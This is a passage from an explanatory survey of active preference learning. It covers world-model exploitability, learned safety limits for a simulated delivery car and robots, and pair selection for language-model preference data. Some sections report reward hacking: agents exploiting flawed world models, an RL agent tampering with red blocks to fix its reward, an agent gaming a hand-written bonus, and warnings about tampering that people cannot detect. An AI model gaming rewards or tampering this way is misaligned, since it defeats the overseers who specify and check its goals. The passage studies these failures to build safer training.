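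*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if one policy earns more than another in the model but less in reality. The paper proves that essentially every imperfect world model is exploitable when the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies exactly as reality does or rate them all equally. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not prevent exploitability. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states and actions.

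This result counts even tiny reversals, which may not matter in practice. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without a reversal in which both gaps exceed a tolerance ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for any single step, from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely wrong one. The safe horizon, in steps, is

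H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

With a tolerance of 1 point and a largest error δ of 0.01, the agent can safely plan about 11 steps ahead. To plan 101 steps ahead, it needs a δ of 0.0001. If the model lets the agent walk through a wall, it always predicts the wrong end state for that step, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 2 steps, even if every other prediction is perfect.

### Judging realism instead of quality

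RENEW uses preferences to correct the world model. The labeller sees two generated clips and chooses the more realistic one, whether or not it shows good behaviour. The method keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward of each clip with its log-likelihood under the world model:

ℓ(A) = log p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) + log p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) + …

P(A more realistic than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))))

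Suppose the agent steps towards a wall, and the world model assigns a 60% chance to passing through it and a 30% chance to staying put. For single-step clips, the formula reduces to a ratio of these probabilities, so the predicted chance that the labeller finds staying put more realistic is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or 33%. If the labeller chooses staying put, the loss is 1.1, and training makes staying put more likely relative to passing through.

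Labellers would need clear instructions to judge only whether the outcome follows from the action, not how common the action is. If a labeller rejected a clip of a car swerving into a crowd because drivers rarely do that, the label would train the world model to assign too low a probability to the consequences of swerving. The world model would then be worse at generating the accidents that matter most for training a reward model.

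RENEW aims its questions at transitions where the world model's predictions are uncertain. It trains an ensemble of three world models and favours starting states where their predictions disagree. After each round of labels, it retrains the models and measures their disagreement again.

Learning a world model from such comparisons alone is very inefficient, because each comparison shows only which of two guesses is better, while a recorded transition shows the whole next state. On four small puzzle games, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million comparisons to match ordinary training on 1,000 recorded transitions, although the million comparisons gave a much lower error on a sliding-tile puzzle.

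Correcting an existing model takes far fewer labels. The researchers first trained each member of the ensemble on 500 recorded maze transitions, then used 1,600 preferences to correct it.

| Size of maze | Correct transitions before repair | After uniform questions | After targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
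| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Targeting helped most in the small mazes. In the two largest, the confidence intervals for uniform and targeted questions overlap.

Targeting can also preserve what the model has already learned. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 uniform preferences increased the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while targeted ones reduced it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that uniform questions overwrite predictions that were already correct. But targeting made little difference in a test that they interpret as training from scratch, perhaps because the model was about equally uncertain everywhere. On two control tasks with continuous movement, uniform questions did better when each question compared two candidate outcomes. Ensemble disagreement was a noisier indicator of the model's errors on these tasks.

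All these labels came from a program that knew the true next state and chose the prediction closer to it. People would probably notice an agent passing through a wall, but they may not be able to tell which of two nearly identical positions is more accurate. The experiments measured the accuracy of the world models, but not whether agents trained in the repaired models exploited them less.

Human labellers already see material that RENEW could use, such as the impossible driving clips that people skipped in the study of DROPJ. If labellers recorded why they skipped each clip, developers could use the impossible ones to correct the world model instead of discarding them.

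### Predicting where a world model will fail

Developers could check generated clips automatically before showing them to anyone. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games. They use "hallucination" for output that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen, and they distinguish three kinds:

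- The model misreads the scene before predicting anything, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from its training data.
- The model ignores the agent's actions and generates much the same future whatever the agent does.
- The prediction drifts into impossible events, such as a ball that teleports back into play after a point in Pong.

Hansen and Wang developed three warning signals that need no labels or further training. The first measures how much a predicted state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second measures how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of turning noise into an image. The third measures how much the results vary when the same moment is generated several times from different noise. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of movement in the scene, because busy scenes raise all three.

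They measured real error by comparing about 9,000 generated clips with what actually happened, and checked whether each clip was more accurate than freezing the last known frame. Each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error. In identifying clips that were no better than a frozen frame, the signals scored 0.92 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the amount of movement alone scored 0.93. The signals had a clearer advantage in detecting ignored actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80 for movement.

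Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination comes mainly from gaps in the training data, and they tested two ways to fill them. Sampling every task equally during further training, instead of favouring tasks with longer recordings, reduced all three warning signals and made generated clips more accurate. For ten new tasks, they used the world model to find actions predicted to cause a lot of hallucination, ran them in the task's simulator and trained on the results.

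With 50 trajectories per task collected this way, an agent planning with the world model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.276 without new data. Trajectories from expert agents or human players raised the score to 0.362, while those from random actions lowered it to 0.228. The quality of the data therefore mattered a lot, although each score is an average over only three attempts per task.

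This kind of data collection is safe in a simulator, but a delivery car can't drive at pedestrians to collect data on their reactions. RENEW avoids that risk by using judgements of imagined outcomes, but each label provides less information.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

The reward models and the world model tend to be unreliable in the same places because both lack data on unusual behaviour. If the car's recordings contain no close passes, the reward models have no labels for them and the world model has no examples of how a pedestrian responds. A search for trips on which the reward models disagree will therefore find scenes that the world model is likely to get wrong. The search may also select a clip because of the error itself. A smeared or distorted pedestrian looks unlike anything in the labelled data, so the reward models may disagree about it even though it raises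 no real question about what people want.

Separate uncertainty estimates for the dynamics and reward models, such as those in Sim-OPRL, can distinguish these cases. Pace and colleagues derive an upper bound on the agent's loss of performance, with one term for dynamics errors and another for reward errors. Quadrupling the number of recordings roughly halves the dynamics term, and quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the reward term, but neither kind of data reduces the other term. *UBP2* also trains separate ensembles for dynamics and reward, and chooses its questions by predicted preference and reward uncertainty.

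If the car's reward models disagree about a generated trip but its world models agree, the trip is a good candidate for asking how well the car drove. If the world models disagree too, the developers should first ask whether the trip is realistic, or find better data on how such situations unfold. Footage from traffic cameras or records of other cars' near misses could improve the world models without labels of good and bad driving. The reward would remain uncertain, but the generated close passes would become realistic enough for people to judge.

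The world models can also all make the same error. Human judgements of realism can catch some of these errors, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues intend them only for obvious violations of physics. If every world model predicts that a car on a wet road will stop three metres shorter than it really would, the clip will look normal and the labeller may approve a following distance that would cause a crash. Finding that error requires measurements of real braking.

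## Learning what is dangerous from imagined accidents

The cautious objective for the delivery car subtracts 3 points for each close pass of a pedestrian. A car that follows it will still make two close passes whenever they gain more than 6 points of progress. Developers who find this unacceptable can set a limit instead of a price. They train a cost model to predict violations, and the agent then has to

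maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

where d is the highest expected cost that the developers will accept.

### Limits and penalties

A limit can still work after changes that make a penalty fail. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, compared the two in a driving simulator, with rules such as staying in lane and keeping away from other cars. They tuned a penalty for breaking these rules on a car whose goal was to hold a certain speed. When they changed the goal to pulling over, the penalty was too strong and the car did not pull over. When three vehicles blocked the road, the penalty was too weak and the car tried to drive through them. When the same rules were set as a limit instead, the car pulled over in the first case and stopped in the second, without retuning. *SafeDojo* (2026) also estimates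 reward and cost separately, for robots that practise inside a video world model, where collisions cause no damage.

Comparisons alone cannot teach a limit. They show which of two trips is more dangerous but leave a constant undetermined, so both trips could be acceptable or neither. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, therefore use safe and unsafe labels as well. They treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary trip exactly at the limit, whose learned cost they set to 0:

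P(labelled safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(cost))

A trip with a cost of −2 has an 88% chance of being labeled safe, and a trip with a cost of 2 has a 12% chance.

### Where to ask about a limit

Violations are rare in ordinary data. If one trip in a thousand is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 trips will contain about one dangerous one, and a model that calls every trip safe will be 99.9% accurate.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose the car loses 1 point by refusing a safe trip and 49 points by driving a dangerous one. If p is the probability that a trip is dangerous, refusing it has an expected loss of 1 − p and driving it has an expected loss of 49p. The car should drive only if p is below 2%. A reliable label would remove the loss from whichever choice the car would otherwise make, so

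value of a label = the smaller of 49p and 1 − p

This value peaks at 0.98 when p is 2%. It is 0.5 when p is 50%, 0.1 when p is 90%, and 0.05 when p is 0.1%. The most useful trip to ask about is therefore one that is 98% likely to be safe. Uncertainty sampling would choose a trip at 50%, where a label is about half as useful. The calculation leaves out what a label reveals about other trips, and it assumes the model is well calibrated at 2%, which is hard to check when accidents are rare.

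Reward also affects which questions are worth asking. Lindner and colleagues study an agent that knows the reward of every option but has to learn the costs from noisy answers. To tell which side of the limit an option falls on, the agent's uncertainty about its cost must be smaller than its distance from the limit. Averaging n answers reduces the error in proportion to 1/√n, so an option half as far from the limit takes four times as many answers. They prove that the number of questions needed is at least proportional to the largest value of

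(uncertainty about the option's cost)² / (its distance from the limit)²

among options whose reward is at least that of the best safe option. Every option with a higher reward than the best safe one must break the limit, since otherwise it would be the best safe option itself. The questions should therefore resolve doubts about the tempting violations and the best safe option, especially those near the limit.

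The best safe option isn't known in advance, so the ACOL algorithm keeps a list of options that could still be the best. In this invented example, a cost above 0 breaks the limit.

| Trip | Progress | Plausible range of cost | Does its cost still matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −0.4 to −0.1 | No, it is almost certainly safe |
| B | 3 | −0.5 to 0.5 | No, it makes less progress than A even if it is safe |
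| C | 8 | 0.2 to 0.9 | No, it almost certainly breaks the limit |
| D | 7 | −0.2 to 0.3 | Yes |

B has the widest range, so a method that queried wherever uncertainty was greatest would choose it. ACOL instead reduces the uncertainty about D and stops when no such trips remain.

In the driving simulator, ACOL needed fewer answers than the other methods, but still about 100,000. Narrower ranges, which Lindner and colleagues chose by tuning, reduced this to about 1,000. ACOL still found the correct solution every time, but without a guarantee. A rule that tried only options already known to be safe was very inefficient in a simple one-dimensional problem and got stuck in all the others. An agent that can break the limit in simulation can therefore learn much faster where the limit is.

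False alarms are another reason to ask about predicted violations. If the cost model wrongly marks a harmless street as dangerous, the car will never drive there, so it will never collect evidence of the mistake. Asking about a generated trip down that street can expose the error.

An expert's movements can also reveal a limit that the expert never violates. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents GP-ACL, a method that estimates the shape of an unknown obstacle from paths that avoid it.

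1. Draw several plausible boundaries from a statistical model of the obstacle.
2. Find the most uncertain point on each boundary.
3. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest safe path between them is likely to touch the obstacle there.
4. Ask for a demonstration from start to goal, and update the model.

For a simulated quadcopter, GP-ACL correctly classified 99.2% of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.2% when the starts and goals were random. For three obstacles around a simulated wheeled vehicle, it scored 99.6% to 100%, compared with 94.9% to 99.1%, and most of the difference was near the boundaries. However, the demonstrations came from an optimiser that always took a locally shortest path. A human driver who leaves a wide margin would make the obstacle look larger than it is. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement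 Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) study the related problem of how an agent should explore to infer the constraints behind an expert's behaviour, and prove bounds on how many samples it needs.

### False alarms and missed dangers

The form of the labels affects which mistakes a cost model makes. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) divides each trajectory into segments, and a labeller marks a segment as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. The paper's method, RLSF, gives every step its segment's label and trains a classifier on the steps. The only steps with wrong labels are safe ones that share a segment with an unsafe step. If a harmless stretch of road appears in 20 safe segments and 30 unsafe ones, the classifier will estimate a 40% chance that it is safe and classify it as dangerous.

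All the errors are therefore false alarms, and an agent that stays within the learned limit also stays within the true one. This guarantee assumes that the labels cover every state and that the labeller never overlooks a danger. Shorter segments reduce false alarms but require more labels. In the driving tasks, Chirra and colleagues had to label single steps because an untrained car drove so badly that almost every longer segment would have been unsafe.

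RLSF sends a trajectory to the labeller only if it contains enough states that the labeller has never seen, and stops when nothing new appears. This took about 1,950 queries on average and worked better than random or high-entropy selection with a budget of 2,000. In seven of 11 simulated control tasks, RLSF reached roughly 80% or more of the performance of an agent that knew the true cost. A cost learned while training one simulated robot also worked for another with a different body, without new labels. But the trajectories all came from the agent's own attempts, so the agent had to reach a danger before that danger could be labelled. The labels also came from a program rather than a person.

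Li and colleagues identify the opposite bias in standard Bradley–Terry costs. In safety tasks, one accident often leads to others, so a few trajectories have very high costs. Suppose 90 of 100 trips cost 0 and the other 10 cost 50 each. The average is 5, which exceeds a limit of 4. A learned cost that assigns those 10 trips only 20 each would still rank every trip correctly, but its average of 2 would appear to satisfy the limit.

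Their remedy, PbCRL, is a "dead zone", a margin δ that unsafe trajectories have to clear:

loss for an unsafe trajectory = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(cost − δ)))]

When the learned cost is 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin pushes the cost higher. The table compares the methods on three tasks in which a simulated robot must avoid obstacles. Each cell gives the true cost, then the return.

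| Task and cost limit | True cost known | Standard Bradley–Terry | RLSF | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7; 23.5 | 27.0; 24.3 | 8.2; 5.8 | 18.5; 23.4 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2; 4.8 | 41.9; 4.1 | 20.1; 1.1 | 34.9; 3.2 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3; 9.0 | 50.8; 9.0 | 4.3; −2.0 | 37.5; 8.7 |

The standard method exceeded the cost limit in all three tasks, while RLSF was so cautious that it achieved little. Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's caution to learning from segments. Chirra and colleagues used single-step labels in their versions of Goal and Push, and reported a return of 24.7 on Goal with a cost of 35.1 against a limit of 40. RLSF can therefore do better with more detailed labels than the table shows.

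PbCRL needs a suitable margin, since a margin of 2 made the agent overly cautious. Li and colleagues adjust the margin during training until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the share labellers report. Without new labels during training, the agent's cost on Goal rose to 22.7, above the limit. Li and colleagues also assume the labels contain no noise.

### A test with human contractors

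*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could teach an agent about danger through imagined trajectories. It used ReQueST, which had previously been tested only in simple two-dimensional environments with simulated users. The agent sees a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and has 900 steps, about 15 seconds, to eat three apples. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button.

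One version of the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. The other contains two red blocks, and the distance between them determines the reward that an ordinary reinforcement learner receives. Touching a block counts as unsafe because it can corrupt the reward. Each version comes in three sizes, and the dangers are closer to the apples in the smaller arenas.

Rahtz and colleagues trained and ran the agent in five stages.

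1. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying to avoid the dangers. Their 160 person-hours produced about 15,000 trajectories for training the world model.
2. The world model generated 500 clips from random actions. Over eight hours, a contractor drew a curve under each clip to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. Rahtz and colleagues call these curves reward sketches.
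3. A reward model learned from the sketches, and a search then generated 100 clips with high predicted reward and 100 with low predicted reward.
4. A contractor sketched these 200 clips in two hours, and the reward model trained again.
5. In the real arena, the agent imagined 128 sequences of actions, followed the first half of the one with the highest predicted reward, and planned again.

The reward model outputs a single number for both progress and danger, so this is not a constrained agent, but the sketching instructions imposed something like a limit. Contractors were told to raise the curve gradually as the agent approached an apple, and to drop it straight to its minimum as soon as the agent came too close to an edge or a block, even if an apple was nearby. They were not to draw any values between zero and the minimum.

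### Falls, apples and blocks

In the arena with the cliff edge, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinary agent learned to eat all three apples, but it fell more than 900 times first, even in the best case. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half its episodes.

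The falls during ReQueST's training were all mistakes contractors made while exploring, so more careful exploration could bring the number close to zero. But Rahtz and colleagues also chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the real arena. The reported count excludes any falls in those trials, and developers could not safely tune an agent this way if a fall did real damage.

In the arena with the blocks, the ordinary agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could and barely attempted the task, because separating the blocks fixed its reward at a high level for the rest of the episode. ReQueST produced the only agent that could do the task, though that agent touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas. It had an advantage because moving the blocks could not alter the sketches it learned from.

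Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained an unsafe event, retrained the world model and collected new sketches. This made no significant difference to the agent's safety in either arena, probably because the contractors were told to mark the approach to a danger as bad, so the world model only had to show the agent nearing an edge, not falling.

They also replaced the sketches with the three labels from the original ReQueST (good, unsafe and neutral). The resulting agent could barely eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples labelled good. With sketches, it could learn from every clip in which an apple came into view.

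The sketches rewarded being near an apple, so the best strategy would have been to walk up to one and stand there. The reward model received one image at a time, so it could not detect that an apple had just disappeared. Rahtz and colleagues therefore wrote a rule by hand that added 100 points when the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The agent sometimes exploited this rule, rather than the reward learned from human labels, by repeatedly approaching an apple and turning sharply away to earn the bonus.

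The study doesn't establish how much the 200 optimised clips contributed. Rahtz and colleagues trained reward models on different fractions of the sketches and found that performance levelled off at about 250, but each fraction mixed random and optimised clips. They also measured performance in apples eaten, whereas the low-reward clips were mainly useful for teaching the agent about danger. The experiment supports labelling imagined trajectories, but it doesn't show that searching for extreme ones makes an agent safer.

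### When the world model has not seen the danger

Learning about danger from safe recordings requires states that are nearly unsafe. An agent has to approach an edge before falling off it, so there is some warning. There is almost none when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, because the cup is safe until the grip opens. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording dropped plastic cups instead and hoping that the world model generalises. In other cases, the agent may stay safe by keeping close to behaviour that people rated highly, but this would not have worked with the blocks, because they stood between the agent and the apples.

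In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show how a world model can go wrong when it predicts beyond its training data. They trained one on recordings in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden area. When the imagined car drove into the area, the model moved it instantly to a safe place. A cost model trained on these imagined clips would learn that the area is harmless.

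Their method, UNISafe, treats a predicted transition as a failure if an ensemble's predictions for it differ too much. They used it in a safety filter, a program that checks a robot's planned action and replaces it if it could lead to failure. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Did not finish |
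|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Trained only on successes | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% |

The version that used total uncertainty also reacted to ordinary randomness in how the blocks moved, so it blocked many harmless actions. Epistemic uncertainty was a better guide to unknown dangers.

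Examples of failure mattered more here than they did for Rahtz and colleagues, perhaps because their contractors had also labelled near misses. The filter trained only on successes had no labels for danger, so it treated everything unfamiliar as a failure. Avoiding the unfamiliar can protect a robot in use, but it doesn't reveal which unfamiliar situations are dangerous. Applying the same rule to imagined trajectories would remove some of the accidents that people most need to judge.

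A world model can also be wrong when its uncertainty is low. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this by comparing each prediction with what the robot then observes. Its filter becomes more cautious after large errors and assumes the worst outcome within the resulting range. The method needs real observations, so it can correct the filter during operation but cannot check an imagined accident beforehand.

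Imagined outcomes can help recognise danger even when they are imperfect. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a detector that uses a robot's own video model to imagine the result of a proposed action. Adding this imagined result raised the detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on dangerous and safe cases, from 75.6% to 81.0% on one dataset and from 72.1% to 77.4% on another. Imagining a future without basing it on the proposed action added less than one point. In recordings of a real robot, the imagined images lost detail beyond about 0.3 seconds, so the detector has less information about accidents that take longer to develop.

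### Whether people can recognise the danger

The clips in the apple task were often blurry, with apples that faded in and out of view. Contractors were instructed to draw a zero whenever they could not tell what was happening. A fall too blurred to recognise would therefore have counted as neutral, and the reward model would have learned that such a fall was better than standing near the edge. Letting contractors skip unclear moments would avoid this.

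The instructions told the contractors that the edge and the red blocks were the dangers, so the experiment tested whether people could spot a known danger in a generated clip, not whether they could discover an unknown one. Only one contractor drew the sketches in each round, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether different people would put the limit in the same place.

Touching a red block is tampering that anyone can see, but Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may tamper in ways people cannot recognise, and that imagining the behaviour beforehand would not help if the person watching it saw nothing wrong. They expect such cases to require scalable oversight, methods that help people supervise behaviour they could not judge unaided. In one proposed method, AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them.

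## Generating and selecting text to train preference models

Text avoids the main difficulty with imagined driving clips, which is making them realistic. When a language model writes a response, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), so developers know the next state exactly without a world model. A response may contain false statements, but a labeller can read all of it, and every step from one state to the next is possible. Realism becomes a problem again only in longer transcripts, where developers have to simulate the replies of a user or a software tool.

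Responses are also quick to generate. ReQueST took over three minutes to produce one driving clip, while *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 responses to each of about 60,000 prompts in roughly 600 GPU hours, or little more than a second per response. Thirty responses make 435 pairs per prompt, or about 26 million in total, so the hard part is choosing which pairs to label.

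### The ActiveUltraFeedback loop

The system works through the prompts in batches of 64.

1. Generate: 30 open-weight language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answer the prompt. A random instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest adds variety.
2. Score: an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen reward model (a simple epistemic neural network) predicts each response's reward, with upper and lower confidence bounds.
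3. Select: a rule picks one pair of responses per prompt.
4. Label: a judge rates both responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average wins.
5. Retrain: the heads train on the new labels together with the earlier ones.

The judge is Qwen3-235B, a language model that is also one of the 30 writers. Its score for each quality is an average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it gives each digit. For example, a 60% probability on 5 and 40% on 4 gives a score of 4.6. Using a single digit as the score would have left about 15% of pairs tied. Letting the judge reason first worked less well, because it then usually put all the probability on one digit.

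Melikidze and colleagues compared selection rules by building a dataset with each rule and training a new language model and a new reward model on each dataset. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

### Four rules for picking a pair

Each response has a range of plausible rewards, so each comparison has a range of plausible probabilities:

highest P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(upper(A) − lower(B))))

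lowest P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(lower(A) − upper(B))))

The main rules use these ranges differently:

- **InfoMax** picks the pair with the largest difference between the highest and lowest probability. It looks only for uncertainty.
- **Double Thompson Sampling (DTS)** draws a random reward for every response from within its bounds and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again until a different response comes top.
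- **Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS)** takes the top response from one draw and the bottom response from another.
- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair with the highest value of the first formula. This usually means pairing the response that has the highest upper bound with the one that has the lowest lower bound.

InfoMax and DTS come from research on dueling bandits, problems in which a learner compares options two at a time to find the best. Melikidze and colleagues introduced DRTS and DeltaUCB to find pairs with a large gap in quality.

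Suppose five responses to one prompt have these bounds: A, 3.5 to 4.5; B, 3 to 4.2; C, −2 to 2; D, −1 to 2; and E, −4 to −3.

| Rule | Pair | Chance that the judge prefers the first response |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | C and D | 2% to 95% |
| DTS | A and B | 33% to 82% |
| DRTS | A or B, with E | above 99% |
| DeltaUCB | A and E | above 99% |

Comparing A with E scores close to zero on information gain because the answer is nearly certain. But pairs like this trained much better language models than uncertain pairs did.

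### Uncertain pairs against large gaps

The table shows results for prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The language model's score is its average on four tests, covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. The reward model's score comes from RewardBench 2. Before training, the language model scored 0.506 and the reward model scored 0.290.

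| Selection rule | Mean judge score, chosen and rejected | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 and 3.6 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 and 3.2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 4.9 and 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.8 and 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 and 2.1 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 4.9 and 1.6 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large Qwen3 model over small one | 4.5 and 2.9 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

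For language models, InfoMax achieved about a third as much gain as random pairs, and DRTS achieved nearly three times as much. InfoMax also did worse than random pairs on three other collections of prompts. Much, but not all, of the advantage of large gaps comes from the helpfulness test, in which a language model compares responses. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.083 with DRTS and 0.036 with random pairs.

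The results for reward models are less clear. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise, so the table shows no meaningful difference between InfoMax and random selection. When they repeated their own two methods with five random seeds, the average gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the gain from the single run with random pairs. DeltaUCB beat random selection on all four collections of prompts, but by only 0.023 on two of them.

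The paper's main claim is that its methods match or beat earlier ones with one-sixth of the labels. For language models, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 chosen at random or by the dueling-bandit rules. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match training on the full dataset, a saving of only about a third.

The saving also applies only to labels, because every prompt still needs a response from each writer. Using ten writers, the five largest and the five smallest, kept most of the gain (0.090, compared with 0.112 for all 30). Using only the 15 largest gave a gain of just 0.017, probably because their responses were too similar in quality.

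### Why the most uncertain pair can be a poor one to train on

Melikidze and colleagues trained these language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the Bradley–Terry loss but needs no separate reward model. In place of a reward, it uses

β × log(probability of the response now / its probability before training)

where β is a constant. Training therefore makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the pair serves as an example of what to do and what to avoid. It teaches little if the two responses are almost equally good.

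InfoMax often pairs two weak responses from small models, because small models are erratic and the ensemble's uncertainty about their responses is high. Its uncertainty is low for recent large models, which get consistently high scores. DTS has the opposite problem, since it pairs two excellent responses.

The gap in quality between the two responses seems to matter more than the quality of the better one. A weak response paired with a weaker one can still show the direction of improvement. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which inspired DRTS and DeltaUCB, used preferred responses from a 3-billion-parameter model to train an 8-billion-parameter model. It reports that this matched training on an established dataset with much better preferred responses.

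However, the benefit of large gaps depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues also tried IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. The advantage of DRTS over random pairs fell from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. InfoMax still did much worse than random selection with both alternatives.

The candidates also have to differ widely in quality. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of the models' own responses. Their selection rule chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The rule gave no consistent advantage over random pairs and made each cycle about 20 times slower. Responses from a single model probably vary less in quality than responses from 30 models, which would fit the poor result for the 15 largest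 models. The rule did prevent some runs with a small model from collapsing. Oh and colleagues tested no other selection rule.

### Reward models and close calls

As a language model improves, more of its responses will be good, so the reward model has to tell good responses from slightly better ones. Training it on pairs where one response is obviously better does little to improve this ability.

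Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore recommend pairs whose order is still in doubt. Their rule estimates the difference in reward between two responses, with a margin of error, and picks the pair with the highest value of

margin of error − size of the estimated difference

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 3 ± 2 and another has 0.2 ± 0.8. A rule based only on uncertainty would choose the first pair, but its whole range is above zero, so its order is already clear. The new rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the uncertainty, which gives scores of −1 and 0.6, so it chooses the second pair.

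In theory, the new rule can require far fewer labels. For example, 99 of 100 unrelated pairs might have a true difference of 1, and the other a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that reduces every margin equally needs about 100/0.1², or 10,000 labels. The new rule stops collecting labels for each easy pair once its order is clear, so it needs about 100 + 1/0.1², or 200.

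Zhao and Jun tested the rule on human preferences about helpful and harmless responses, training only the final layer of a reward model on top of a frozen language model with 2 billion parameters. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on data selected by the rule predicted unseen preferences better than those trained on data selected at random or by four other rules. They also tended to pick better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two larger reward models, although some differences were within statistical error.

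In the example with five responses, this rule would choose C and D, as InfoMax does, and put A and E last. Its success doesn't contradict InfoMax's poor results for language models, because Zhao and Jun did not train language models on the selected pairs and leave open how their reward models would affect such training. But the results for reward models are mixed, since on one collection of prompts InfoMax gained 0.306 on RewardBench 2 and random selection gained 0.360. The two studies also used different labels and ranges of responses, so they don't establish that close calls are always best for reward models.

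Closely matched pairs also need more labels when the aim is to find the best of several fixed options. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) allocates comparisons in proportion to the variance of the answer, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one option is preferred to the other. A pair split 50–50 gets almost three times as many comparisons as one split 90–10, because only averaging over more answers can show which option is slightly ahead.

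Uncertainty can also determine who labels a pair. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain pairs to a stronger language model during training and uses its answers immediately. The method does not retrain the reward model on those answers, though the paper suggests doing so as a natural extension.

### Changing one feature at a time

None of these selection rules can find an error that the whole ensemble shares, such as a preference for padded answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five strong reward models still had biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), and it also found biases towards the styles of particular language models. A style bias could explain the low score in the last row of the results table, where the chosen response always came from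 the same large model. The reward model trained on those pairs may have learned to recognise that model's style instead of good answers, although Melikidze and colleagues attribute the score more generally to a lack of variety.

Two ordinary responses differ in many ways, so their scores don't show which difference mattered. A counterfactual edit changes only one feature of a response, to test whether that feature affects the reward. Angluin's algorithm for learning logical rules used the same idea.

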